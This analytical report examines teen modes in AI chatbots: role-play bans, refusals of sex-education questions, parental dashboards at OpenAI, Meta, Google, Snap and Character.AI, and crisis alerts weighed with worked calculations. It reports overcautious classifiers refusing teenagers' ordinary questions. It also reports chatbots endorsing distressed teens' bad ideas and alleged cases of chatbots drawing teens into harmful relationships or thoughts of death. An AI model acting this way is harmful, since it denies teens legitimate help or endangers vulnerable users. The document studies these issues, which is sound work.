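Suppose a 16-year-old is writing a story about two girls at a boarding school and asks for the scene in which they admit that they like each other. According to OpenAI's announcement, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with a teenager. Taken literally, this would rule out writing the scene, as well as helping her with many of the plays she will read at school.

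The Model Spec sets a better limit by banning first-person romantic role-play, in which the chatbot speaks to the user as a character. ChatGPT can still narrate the scene but can't play one of the girls opposite her. ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens* reports that the ban applies even if the user presents the role-play as fiction, history or education. Otherwise, anyone could get around the ban by calling the role-play fiction.

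The ban on romantic role-play rules out a use that helped some of the teenagers on Reddit. Some had learned what they wanted from a relationship by acting it out, and one teenager gained the confidence to speak to a crush. ChatGPT could still help such a teenager decide what to say and think through how the other person might react, without playing the crush. The equivalent ban on violence is harder to justify. It covers first-person violent role-play even when nothing is graphic, so a strict reading would forbid a sword fight in a 13-year-old's fantasy adventure.

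Sex education is a difficult case for the content rules. According to the headline of Ortutay's article, ChatGPT for Teens "doesn't talk about sex or suicide", but the rules OpenAI describes are narrower. They restrict explicit sexual content and are meant to leave teenagers able to learn. A 14-year-old who asks how contraception works, or whether what happened to her at a party was consensual, should get a clear answer.

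A cautious classifier may block a teenager's ordinary question about sex because it contains many of the same words as a request for something explicit. Companies have a strong incentive to accept that mistake, since unnecessary refusals don't make headlines the way explicit replies to minors do. The teenager may then turn to a worse source or ask nobody. Tests of teen modes should therefore include ordinary questions about sex and count a refusal as a failure.

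The third case is a lonely boy who asks a chatbot whether it cares about him. Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT can't say that it does. Flatly saying that it is a language model without feelings would be accurate, but he might take it as another rejection, and OpenAI also promises not to be condescending. The experiment with the two transcripts suggests that anxious adolescents are most likely to want the comforting answer.

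A good reply could tell him, honestly and kindly, that ChatGPT is an AI and doesn't have feelings for anyone, that what he has described sounds lonely, and that it can help him work out who he might talk to. ChatGPT should then stay with the subject he raised, because immediately referring him elsewhere would also end the conversation. None of the experiments described here tested this reply against the alternatives.

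It also matters how often a chatbot reminds users that it isn't a person, which product teams asked Neugnot-Cerioli about. She cites a British survey in which 35% of 9- to 17-year-olds said that chatting with a chatbot felt like talking to a friend. Among those with special educational needs or a condition that required professional help, the figure was 50%. For the lonely boy, one honest answer when he asks would probably help more than a notice every twenty minutes that he learns to ignore.

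### Whether refusal protects teenagers or sends them elsewhere

Defenders of strict refusal can point out that the teenagers who most want a devoted companion are often the ones with the weakest relationships elsewhere. A company that knows this and still offers them one is taking advantage of them. Some teenagers on Reddit also cut down after platforms introduced restrictions, so a frustrating product can help users break a habit. A chatbot that keeps flirting after a 14-year-old says no may also teach them something harmful about consent.

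Critics reply that refusing a teenager's request doesn't remove the wish behind it. She can open another app or sign up for the same one as an adult, and the audit suggests that signing up as an adult may work for at least a week. On an adult account, she would lose the content rules along with the relationship rules. Namvarpour and colleagues found that some young users supported limits on sexual material but objected to also losing comfort and creative play.

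The outcome depends on how many teenagers leave and how harmful the alternative is. Suppose strict refusal removes all the harm for teenagers who stay, and those who leave switch to a product twice as harmful as the original. Refusal then reduces the total harm as long as fewer than half of them leave. If the alternative is five times as harmful, the limit falls to a fifth. None of the studies described here measured either number. Companies could help by reporting how many teen accounts become inactive after a new restriction, though they can't see what those teenagers use instead.

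The case for refusal is strongest for sexual and romantic role-play in which the chatbot plays the partner. The potential harm is serious, many teenagers say they don't want this kind of role-play, and ChatGPT's example shows that a company can enforce a ban fairly reliably. The case is weakest for refusing to discuss whole subjects, such as sex, sadness or loneliness, because a teenager with a genuine question could be harmed most by having to go elsewhere.

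Rules about dependence and claimed feelings needn't require refusals. ChatGPT can discuss the quarrel for as long as the girl wants without telling her that it will always be there. She would get most of what she came for, so she would have little reason to look for another app. But a teenager who already has a devoted companion will notice when it suddenly becomes formal, so the company should announce the change beforehand, explain the reason and keep her old conversations available.

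## Parental dashboards: what parents can see and set

A parental dashboard works only after a parent and a teenager link their accounts, while a teen mode applies whether or not a parent is involved.

### Controls and reports

Controls let a parent change the product, for example by blocking it at night, turning off its memory or removing voice chat. Reports show the parent how the teenager uses it. A control can reduce a teenager's independence, but it doesn't reveal anything about her to the parent. Turning memory off even gives her a little more privacy, because the companion stops bringing up things she confided in earlier chats.

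Reports to parents vary widely in how much they reveal. If the 15-year-old who wrote to ChatGPT about her quarrel had a linked parent, a report on time would show that she chatted for forty minutes, until ten past midnight. A report on topics might list "friendships". A full log would contain every unfair thing she wrote about her friend and her mother. Some products also offer many characters, and a list of a teenager's favourites can reveal much more if it includes "jealous boyfriend" or "therapist" than if it includes only "maths tutor".

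None of the five companies compared below gives parents a full log. A parent who wants one has to open the teenager's phone or buy separate monitoring software.

### Linking accounts in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched account linking in September 2025 with a few settings, described in its *Introducing parental controls* (2025), and has added more since. The rules below come from its current help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

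1. Either the parent or the teenager sends an invitation by text message or email.
2. The other person has to accept it. A parent can link with several teenagers, but a teenager can link with only one parent at a time.
3. The parent gets a page of settings. The teenager can see which ones are on but can't change them.
4. The parent also gets notifications about some serious dangers.
5. Either person can unlink at any time. If the teenager does so, ChatGPT tells the parent, who can no longer change settings or receive notifications. The teen mode stays on, because it depends on the user's age and not on the link.
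6. The link ends when ChatGPT identifies the teenager as 18 or older, and both people are told.

The parent never sees conversations, chat history or what the teenager is doing in real time. OpenAI won't release a transcript even to a parent who has received a safety notification.

OpenAI doesn't describe any report on hours of use either, so the mother would not find out that her daughter had been chatting after midnight.

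A parent who links accounts and changes nothing gets little beyond the notifications. Quiet hours, which block ChatGPT at times the parent chooses, are off by default. Voice, image generation and memory are on by default, as is the setting that lets OpenAI use the teenager's conversations to improve its models. Since a linked teenager can't change the settings her parent manages, a 17-year-old who objects to this use of her conversations has to ask her parent to turn the setting off. It would be better to let either of them turn it off.

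If the mother had set quiet hours from 11 p.m., the girl would not have been able to use ChatGPT at 11:30. She might have gone to sleep or opened another app. OpenAI mentions no exception for a teenager desperate at 2 a.m., so the blocked screen should show a crisis line.

### How other companies' tools compare

Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) announced reports on the topics teenagers raise with Meta AI. Google lets parents switch Gemini on or off in Family Link, its app for supervising children's accounts, but its instructions for doing so are for parents of children under 13. Parents and teenagers can add supervision to an older child's account together. Snap's Family Center has a switch that stops My AI from replying. According to CNN, a teenager who messages My AI after that gets only a note that it has been disabled.

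Character.AI's Parental Insights tool is best treated as a historical example, because Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports that the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) describes the original tool as a weekly email giving a teenager's average daily time on the platform, their most-used characters and the time spent with each. Later help text, which k-ID reproduces, limits the report to screen time. By then there was less to report, because under-18s had lost open-ended chat in November 2025 and, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner, could use only features such as videos and stories.

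| Product | Who starts the link | What a parent can set | What a parent can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Either invites and the other accepts | Quiet hours, study hours, memory, voice, images, sensitive content, use of chats for training | Its own settings and safety notifications |
| Meta AI | A parent who supervises the teenager's account | Time limits and breaks for the whole app | Up to ten topics from the past seven days, and time spent in the app |
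| Gemini | Parent and teenager add supervision together | Device time limits and blocked apps; Gemini on or off for supervised children | Which apps the teenager uses, and for how long |
| My AI in Snapchat | The parent invites and the teenager accepts or refuses | My AI on or off | Whom the teenager has messaged in the past seven days |
| Character.AI (later version) | The teenager invites an adult, who must prove their age | Nothing | Time spent in the app, and when |

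Snap meant its linked family accounts to copy what parents know offline, where they can tell who their child is with but not what they say to each other (Fortune, 2022). Parents can also see whether and how often a teenager uses Snapchat's chatbot, My AI (Today's Parent). The approach works less well for a chatbot, because a mother learns very little from knowing that her daughter spent the evening with My AI, compared with knowing that she spent it with a particular friend.

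*Google could soon let you put your kids' Gemini chats on a timer* (Oberoi, 2026) calls the current choice "all or nothing" and reports signs that Google is working on daily limits for Gemini.

### How much a topic gives away

Meta's reports look like a sensible compromise between showing parents total time and showing them a log. Their headings include School, Travel, Spirituality, Relationships, and Health and Well-being. In Meta's example, a teenager's question about how to cheer up a friend whose siblings ignore him would appear under Relationships. The girl's quarrel probably would too.

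Each heading covers several narrower subjects. Relationships includes friendships and "self-identity", and Health and Well-being includes physical health and "substance use and recovery". When a teenager asks about one of these, Meta shows the parent the heading and every subject under it, so the parent can't tell exactly what the teenager asked. This could also cause a false alarm, since the parent of a boy who asks about a sprained ankle would see "substance use and recovery" listed too.

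An invented example shows how much a broad heading protects a teenager. Suppose 1,000 teenagers use Meta AI in a week, and 400 of them ask something that Meta files under Relationships. Of those 400, 15 ask about self-identity, and 12 of those 15 ask about their sexual orientation. The table shows how likely a father should think it is that his son asked about his sexual orientation.

| What the father sees | Father with no suspicion | Father who already thought it 30% likely |
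|---|---|---|
| No report | 1.2% | 30% |
| "Relationships" | 3% | 52% |
| "Self-identity" | 80% | 99% |

With the narrow label, the report reveals nearly as much as the log would. The broad label protects the boy well from a father who suspects nothing, but much less from one already looking for confirmation. In the case of the quarrel, though, even the exact label "friendships" would leave out almost everything the girl wanted to keep private.

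Showing parents the topics of their teenager's chats is most troubling when Meta AI has refused to answer the question. Meta AI won't discuss suicide, eating disorders, romance or sex with teenagers, and points them to help where appropriate, but Meta still shows parents the topic. A girl who asks about an eating disorder may get no answer, even though her father gets a hint about what she asked. A company that considers a subject too sensitive for its chatbot to discuss should think carefully before including it in a routine weekly report.

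### The five questions applied

All five companies do fairly well at letting teenagers know what their products share. ChatGPT shows the teenager the settings, Meta shows her the same topics her parent sees, and Google publishes a list for supervised children of what their parents can do. Teenagers on Snapchat have to accept the parent's invitation. Character.AI let the teenager invite the adult, but its tracking began when she opened the account. An adult who joined months later would see the accumulated history, which the teenager might not have expected.

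ChatGPT is the most private on content and patterns of use because it reports neither to parents. Character.AI and Google report time spent, which reveals a habit but not what the conversations are about. Snapchat reports human contacts, so parents learn more from its main report about a teenager's friends than about what she does with My AI. Meta comes closest to reporting content.

OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI each describe the same parental controls for a 13-year-old as for a 17-year-old. In ChatGPT, a parent's settings can stay in place for five years and then stop applying on the day the account moves to the adult version. Handing over control gradually would fit the evidence on autonomy better. For example, OpenAI could give teenagers control of the memory and voice settings at 15 and leave parents in control of only quiet hours at 17.

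OpenAI has gone furthest in telling families beforehand what counts as an emergency, by publishing a list of the dangers that lead to a notification. Meta was still developing alerts about suicide and self-harm when it launched its topic reports in April 2026. In *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026) found text for similar alerts in unreleased Gemini code. Character.AI's linking tool offered only time reports.

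Meta does best at prompting parents and teenagers to talk. It publishes eleven questions for parents, written with the Cyberbullying Research Center, such as whether the teenager has ever asked AI something because it felt easier than asking a person. It also suggests that parents look at the topics together with their teenager. This fits the finding that asking helps a little, especially when the parent stays calm. But parents can ignore this advice and read the topics regularly without ever mentioning them. Character.AI's weekly digest, Google's screen-time figures and Snapchat's contact list leave parents to decide what to ask.

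### How many families use them

Companies have published little about how many families use parental controls. Meta reported in April that the number of American teenagers under supervision had more than doubled in a year, but it gave no starting figure, so the increase doesn't show how common supervision is. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky listed the number of linked accounts among the things they still needed to know. They also wrote that parental controls on social media don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

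Easier settings might help parents understand the controls. *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier* (Brooks, 2026) introduces an assistant that lets parents change Google's controls by asking in ordinary language. ChatGPT can also change some settings when a parent asks, though parents still have to find the quiet hours setting in the menu. Neither feature helps parents who don't know the controls exist.

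A dashboard matters only if a family links the accounts, the teenager keeps using the linked one, and she does most of her confiding in that product. Losses at each step compound. In a hypothetical case where 30% of families linked accounts, 80% of those teenagers kept using the linked account, and 60% of their personal chats took place there, the dashboard would cover about 14% of all teenagers' personal chats (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6), assuming that linked and unlinked teenagers chat equally often.

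### How teenagers get around them

A teenager can avoid parental oversight by refusing the invitation, opening a second account, entering a false age, using a different chatbot or unlinking her account. Only unlinking alerts her parent, so a secretive teenager is probably least likely to do that.

Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* (2026) calls an unlinked account the simplest loophole. OpenAI's age prediction may still put that account into the teen mode, but quiet hours and notifications won't apply. The girl could keep the linked account for chemistry and open another one for everything else. Her mother would have no sign of this, because ChatGPT doesn't report use. With a time report, a sudden drop from an hour a day to five minutes might prompt her to ask why.

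Futurism found similar attitudes among Character.AI's users when Parental Insights launched. "Good thing my parents don't know what Character.AI is," one wrote on Reddit. A few comments can't show how common evasion is, and no study described here measures how many teenagers with linked accounts keep a second one.

Parental controls may not take effect immediately, even when a teenager isn't trying to evade them. In November 2025, Zhu tested ChatGPT's controls for FOSI, the online safety institute, using a simulated teen account. *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls* reports delays before the controls took effect, among other gaps. Malwarebytes quotes FOSI's testers as calling ChatGPT's protections "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content". As TechRepublic points out, the test came before ChatGPT for Teens, so it can't establish how the current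 product performs. But OpenAI still warns that some changes apply only to new conversations, so a teenager whose parents turn off memory may be able to continue an existing chat with the old settings.

### Whether dashboards help

No study described here shows that an AI company's dashboard has made teenagers safer or improved conversation at home. The closest evidence is mixed and concerns other products, namely parental control apps and MMGuardian's suicide alerts.

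The family research doesn't fill the gap either, because its measure of behavioural control doesn't cover rules such as shutting off a chatbot at eleven. Quiet hours are easy to defend as protection for sleep, but a teenager who switches to another app may sleep no better.

Companies could test whether reports to parents lead teenagers to tell their parents more or less. Meta, for example, could offer topic reports to a randomly chosen half of the families that sign up for supervision and time reports to the rest. It could then ask parents and teenagers separately every month how much they talk to each other, and compare each family's answers with its earlier ones. Meta would also need to count how many teenagers stop using the linked account, or it could mistake their inactivity for improvement.

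### When home isn't safe

These tools work best for a teenager whose parent links the accounts, reads the reports and responds sensibly, but some parents are absent. Character.AI deleted an unanswered invitation after 14 days, so a girl whose mother never opened the email still had no linked parent. Teenagers with absent parents probably often have greater needs, as seemed to be the case among the Swiss teenagers most inclined to deceive their parents. A teen mode therefore has to protect teenagers adequately without a parent's help.

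Hostile parents are a reason to keep reports narrow. A broad topic heading would do little to reassure a suspicious father who has threatened to throw out a gay son. Meta's topic list includes "alternative faiths" under Spirituality, which could cause trouble for a teenager who is quietly leaving her parents' religion. A report on time spent carries much less of this risk.

An abusive parent can also misuse controls. Suppose a father insists that his daughter accept his ChatGPT invitation. He still can't read her chats, which is a strong argument for OpenAI's design. But he can schedule several blocks of quiet hours, perhaps enough to block her access for most of the day, and he will receive any safety notifications about her. She can unlink at any time, but ChatGPT will notify him, so she isn't really free to unlink if she's afraid of how he will react.

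In most families that notice is reasonable, because a parent who believes quiet hours are in force should know when they aren't. The company can't tell from outside which families these are. But it could let a teenager say privately that telling her parent would put her at risk, then delay the notice for a few days and show her how to reach a child-protection service. Some teenagers would use this just to stay up late, but a few late nights are acceptable if the delay also gives a frightened teenager time to reach help.

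The limit of one linked parent creates another problem when parents have separated. A girl who fears her father can link with her mother instead, but if she has already linked with him, she must unlink first, which notifies him. According to a passage from Character.AI's Safety Center that ConductAtlas reproduces, teenagers could add several parents or guardians, but a parent had to confirm before sharing stopped, which would have given an abusive father a veto. According to the help text that k-ID reproduces, teenagers could disconnect without asking, though the adult was still notified.

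### Letting the teenager choose what to share

A company could let a teenager choose an adult other than a parent. A 16-year-old with an abusive father, for example, might want to name an aunt. Character.AI's later help text referred to a "trusted adult", who had to prove that they were an adult before the link took effect. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets a user name one person to be told about a serious suicide risk, but only adults can use it.

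A 25-year-old who is grooming a girl would pass an age check and, as her chosen adult, could learn when she was using the app or when she was most vulnerable. A chosen adult should therefore have fewer powers than a parent, with no control over settings and no reports on use. Even with these limits, a school counsellor or another adult whose role someone can confirm would be safer than an adult the company knows nothing about.

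A teenager could also choose what to share, one item at a time. At the end of the chat about the quarrel, ChatGPT might offer to help the girl write a two-line message to her mother, such as "Fell out with someone today. Can we talk on Saturday?" She could edit the message, send it or ignore the offer. This would be disclosure as the family researchers use the term.

The button would probably help Elin, who tells her father nearly everything, more than Jonas, who volunteers almost nothing and might never press it. Teenagers with the most to hide would use it least, so it can't replace protection in an emergency. Using it would also stop being voluntary if parents could see that a teenager had declined, since a suspicious parent would then ask what the teenager was hiding. The company should keep refusals out of anything a parent can open.

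## Crisis escalation: when someone else should be told

A teenager who chooses what to tell her parents may leave out the greatest threat to her life. Crisis escalation is meant for such cases. Software scans her chats for signs of serious danger, and what it finds may lead to a notice to a parent or a call to the emergency services.

Nothing the 15-year-old wrote about the quarrel with her friend should trigger crisis escalation. If she had written that she planned to kill herself that weekend, her mother would need to know well before their drive on Saturday.

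### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and that the company had failed to protect or warn young users. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that a federal court let her claims about defective design and failure to warn go ahead. The two sides settled before the court ruled on whether the claims were true.

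Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him explore ways to end his life. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility, and told the court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If both sides' numbers are right, the software detected the danger and the chatbot recommended help, but no person who could have acted heard about it.

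OpenAI launched its parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) links the launch to pressure from families who blamed the company for deaths.

According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines argue that ChatGPT is a defective product because it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Under this theory, called strict liability, they would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but they would still have to prove that the defect caused their son's death, which is hard in any suicide case.

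In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped their case with eleven others against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Most of the people in these cases were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims among the eight cases described in the lawyers' motion, and only two concern minors, Adam Raine and a 17-year-old. The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

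One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says he had no history of mental health problems and alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that persuaded him that life was suffering and death was freedom. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. No court has tested these claims. If they are accurate, the case would be hard for any detector to catch, because a chat about Aristotle looks like homework and the danger would lie in where such chats led over months.

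Eight state attorneys general also filed suits against OpenAI on 14 October, following one by Florida in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that a harmful product was safe. They could win on that point without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. That is fair, and the same caution applies to the company's own account. When Mondaq's article appeared, the court in the Raine case had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a legal duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death.

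### OpenAI's safety notifications

OpenAI's alerts go only to a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's. They covered self-harm when they began in September 2025, and the company has since extended them to two other dangers.

| Danger | Since | What leads to a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | September 2025 | Trained reviewers identify a serious concern |
| Violence | July 2026 | OpenAI closes the account over conversations relating to acts of violence |
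| Disordered eating | August 2026 | Trained reviewers identify behaviour that could signal a health concern |

OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, which predates the eating-disorder alerts, describes how self-harm alerts work. Software picks out messages that suggest serious danger, and a small team of reviewers then checks them for signs of acute distress. If the reviewers find any, the parent gets an email, text message or push notification. The alert names the type of concern and suggests where to find support, but never includes the chat.

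OpenAI's violence alerts are not meant to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion, general anger or abstract questions, according to an update to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish version of its original parental controls announcement. A teenager's violent short story should therefore not trigger an alert, though OpenAI hasn't published how often its systems make this distinction correctly.

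The eating-disorder alerts are harder to judge. OpenAI triggers them for behaviours that "may be associated with disordered eating", a looser standard than the "serious" concern it requires for self-harm. A looser trigger has some merit, since teenagers with eating disorders often don't think they are ill, and a parent can watch meals, which a chatbot can't. The alerts also cover only ordinary chats, not the company's work and coding tools.

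An eating disorder usually develops over weeks or months, so the company has time that it doesn't have with a suicide plan. It could let a 17-year-old go to a parent or doctor herself, and notify her parents only if the signs continued for another week or two. A 13-year-old's parents should hear sooner, but OpenAI describes the same rule for both ages.

Alerts may take a few hours to start working after the accounts are linked. OpenAI warns that they aren't real-time monitoring, and it gives no target for how quickly reviewers should look at a teenager's chat. For its similar service for adults, it aims to finish the review in under an hour.

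In 2025 OpenAI also said it was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in immediate danger and no parent could be reached. On its current parental controls page, OpenAI mentions no such step and tells parents to call emergency services themselves. A parent whose phone is silenced at night may not see the notice in time to call.

### How Meta's alerts differ

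Meta began alerting parents about chats with Meta AI in July 2026, starting with the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes a similar chain, in which a dedicated AI system flags chats where a teenager clearly refers to hurting themselves, even if subtly, and for now a person checks every flagged chat. Only parents who already supervise the teenager's Instagram account receive alerts.

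When a reviewer can't tell what the teenager meant, Meta alerts the parent and accepts that some alerts will be mistaken. OpenAI also accepts some false alarms, but says its reviewers look for acute distress, which suggests a higher bar. When Meta announced alerts for Instagram searches, it acknowledged that sending too many could make them "less useful overall", according to PBS's *Instagram says it will notify parents*. Those alerts require repeated searches within a short time, so Meta is more cautious about alerting parents to a teenager's searches than to what she tells its chatbot. This makes sense, because a pupil may search for suicide statistics for an essay but is less likely to tell a chatbot about hurting herself for that reason.

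Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when an adult or teenager appears to be at imminent risk of suicide while talking to Meta AI. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025. It doesn't report how many of those people were in danger, or what happened when help arrived.

Some states now require companion companies to have a crisis protocol, so the differences between companies may shrink.

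### What the chatbot says first

Most teenagers have no parent linked to their account, so the chatbot's reply may be the only help they get. Two 2025 studies found that the quality of these replies varied widely between products.

In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster and colleagues (2025) tested 25 chatbots by posing as teenagers dealing with suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or drug use. General assistants responded appropriately 83% of the time, compared with 22% for companion chatbots. The assistants referred the teenager to help in 73% of conversations, and the companions in 11%.

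In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) played three troubled teenagers, each of whom put two bad ideas to ten therapy and companion chatbots. The chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, and none opposed all six it heard. Nine supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month. A filter for dangerous words would not catch such replies, because they sound kind.

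Both studies were small and the products have changed since, so the percentages are weak evidence about any chatbot on sale now. The Youth AI Safety Institute's more recent audit of ChatGPT for Teens also found problems with how the chatbot handles crises, though OpenAI disputes some of the findings.

A good reply offers more than a phone number. The experts Yu and colleagues interviewed had noticed chatbots carrying on cheerfully after a young person hinted at pain. One wanted the chatbot to ask what had happened and leave room for an answer. Others warned that a flat refusal could send a teenager elsewhere. Meta asked more than 75 clinicians to review replies to hundreds of prompts, and says it is using their comments to make Meta AI acknowledge a teenager's feelings and avoid ending the conversation too abruptly. A chatbot that keeps discussing the subject also gives the reviewer more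 information.

### One remark or a pattern

In Yu and colleagues' study, parents tended to react to single remarks, while experts tended to react to patterns. One mother said of a suicidal message, "I want a text right now so I can help my child". One expert would have involved parents only as a last resort, because strict rules about AI could backfire with teenagers.

The experts didn't all agree, though. One thought any mention of suicide should be reported, as it would be in a counselling session. Another would have responded to a passing mention by suggesting a crisis line, and told parents only if the mentions continued. A third pointed out that clinicians distinguish vague negative feelings from specific plans.

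Waiting for a second flag before alerting parents would reduce false alarms but delay alerts about teenagers in danger. Suppose that each week a detector has an 80% chance of flagging a teenager who is in danger and a 0.5% chance of flagging one who isn't, with each week's result independent of the others. Over four weeks, a rule that alerts parents after one flag would wrongly alert the parents of about 1 in 50 teenagers who are in no danger. Requiring flags in two different weeks would reduce that to about 1 in 6,700 and still catch 97% of those who are in danger throughout the month. However, it couldn't alert anyone until the second week, which would be too late for some teenagers.

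In practice the pattern rule would prevent fewer mistakes, because a girl who writes gloomy songs may be flagged every week for the same harmless reason.

A company could use the third expert's distinction to combine the two approaches. If a teenager states an intention and mentions a method or a time, the message should go to a reviewer at once, even if the teenager has never written about the subject before. Vague remarks about being tired of everything should be sent only if they recur or become more specific. Reviewers would then need to see enough earlier chat to recognise a pattern, so the teenager would lose some privacy.

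### What the alarms add up to

As with age prediction, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when the condition it detects is rare. Suppose 1,000,000 teenagers use a chatbot and 2,000 of them are in acute danger. The detector flags 80% of those in danger (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99.5% of everyone else (its specificity). Reviewers read every flagged chat and pass on 90% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones.

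| Stage | In danger | Not in danger | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All teenagers | 2,000 | 998,000 | – |
| Flagged by the detector | 1,600 | 4,990 | 76% |
| Passed on by reviewers | 1,440 | 499 | 26% |

Reviewers reduce the share of alerts sent to families whose teenager is in no acute danger from three in four to about one in four. But this means that strangers at the company read the private chats of 4,990 teenagers who are in no acute danger. The reviewers also dismiss 160 teenagers who are in acute danger, and the detector misses another 400, so the families of 560 of the 2,000 teenagers in acute danger get no alert.

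Reviewing therefore spares 4,491 families a false alarm and misses 160 teenagers, or about 28 false alarms avoided for each teenager missed. It is worthwhile if missing a teenager in danger does less than 28 times as much harm as a false alarm. Many parents would say that a death is far more than 28 times as bad as a false alarm. But most missed alerts would not end in a death, and an alert doesn't always prevent one.

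Meta's rule of alerting parents when in doubt changes this balance. Suppose it led reviewers to pass on 97% of true alarms and 40% of false ones. Alerts would then reach the parents of another 112 teenagers in danger and another 1,497 families with no emergency, or about 13 such families for each additional teenager in danger.

These figures assume that every teenager has a linked parent. If only 30% did, and they resembled the rest, the 1,440 correct alerts would fall to 432. Getting more families to link their accounts could then help more than improving the detector.

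### Teenagers who stop writing

The calculations so far assume that teenagers would write the same things whether or not a parent might hear of it, but some won't. Nobody seems to have measured how many hold back because of a chatbot's alerts, though studies of doctors, clinics and schools give a rough range.

Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997), in *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances*, randomly assigned 562 Californian high-school students to hear one of three recordings of a visit to a doctor. In one the doctor promised complete confidentiality, in another the doctor promised confidentiality with exceptions for danger, and in the third the doctor didn't mention it. Of the students who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to discuss sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard neither. The share who would return was 72% after the complete promise,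 62% after the promise with exceptions and 53% after no promise.

The promise of confidentiality with exceptions is the closest match to a chatbot with crisis alerts. When students were promised this instead of complete confidentiality, the number who said they would return fell by about one in seven. The students were imagining a visit, and presumably few were in acute danger, so the drop could be larger among teenagers with something serious to hide.

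Reddy, Fleming and Swain (2002) found a much bigger effect in *Effect of Mandatory Parental Notification on Adolescent Girls' Use of Sexual Health Care Services*. They asked 950 girls under 18 at family-planning clinics in Wisconsin what they would do if the clinic had to tell their parents that they were seeking prescribed contraceptives. In response, 47% said they would stop using the clinic's sexual health services altogether, and another 12% said they would delay or give up some of them. Almost none said they would stop having sex. This is close to a worst case for crisis alerts, because the clinic would have told parents about an ordinary visit, not an emergency.

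School monitoring software falls somewhere between the two. It scans students' school accounts and alerts staff to signs of self-harm or violence. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, 58% of students at schools with such software said they didn't share their true thoughts or ideas because they knew they were being monitored. Those thoughts could be anything from suicidal feelings to jokes about teachers, so the figure probably overstates how many students keep quiet about danger.

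The software also raises false alarms. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that one product had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and that school officials judged nearly two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including some pupils' homework. In Tennessee, a joke that the software flagged led to a 13-year-old girl's arrest. A worried parent checking on a child after a false alarm does much less damage than an arrest, though some parents who used MMGuardian thought they had lost their child's trust because of an alert.

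These pieces fit into one formula. Let *s* be the share of teenagers in danger who stop confiding in the chatbot because alerts exist. *B* is the average benefit of a correct alert, *F* is the harm of a false one, and *L* is what a silenced teenager loses, such as a sympathetic reply and a crisis line. Alerts do more good than harm if:

*1,440 × (1 − s) × B > 499 × F + 2,000 × s × L*

Suppose a false alarm does a tenth as much harm as a correct alert does good. The last two columns give the net benefit, measured in correct alerts, for two assumptions about *L*.

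| Share who fall silent | Correct alerts | Net benefit if silence costs half as much as an alert gains | Net benefit if it costs as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,440 | 1,390 | 1,390 |
| 15% (close to Ford and colleagues) | 1,224 | 1,024 | 874 |
| 47% (Reddy and colleagues, stopping entirely) | 763 | 243 | −227 |
| 59% (Reddy and colleagues, including delay) | 590 | −50 | −640 |

Alerts stop being worthwhile if 57% of teenagers fall silent under the milder assumption, or 40% under the harsher one. A narrow alert would probably silence well under 40%. There is therefore a reasonable case for alerting parents to acute danger, but not to every sad remark, which would push the share who fall silent towards the levels that Reddy and colleagues found.

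A serious objection to this calculation is that it counts silence only among the 2,000. About 12% of American teenagers use AI for emotional support, or 120,000 in a million. If 15% of them also went silent, and each of those 18,000 lost a twentieth of what a correct alert gains, the total loss would equal the gain from 900 correct alerts. That would cancel nearly all the benefit in the table's second row. So it matters a great deal whether teenagers who are miserable but not in crisis understand that nobody will be told.

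### Whom to tell

Telling a parent is the usual choice, but it isn't the only one, and the best choice depends on how urgent the danger is.

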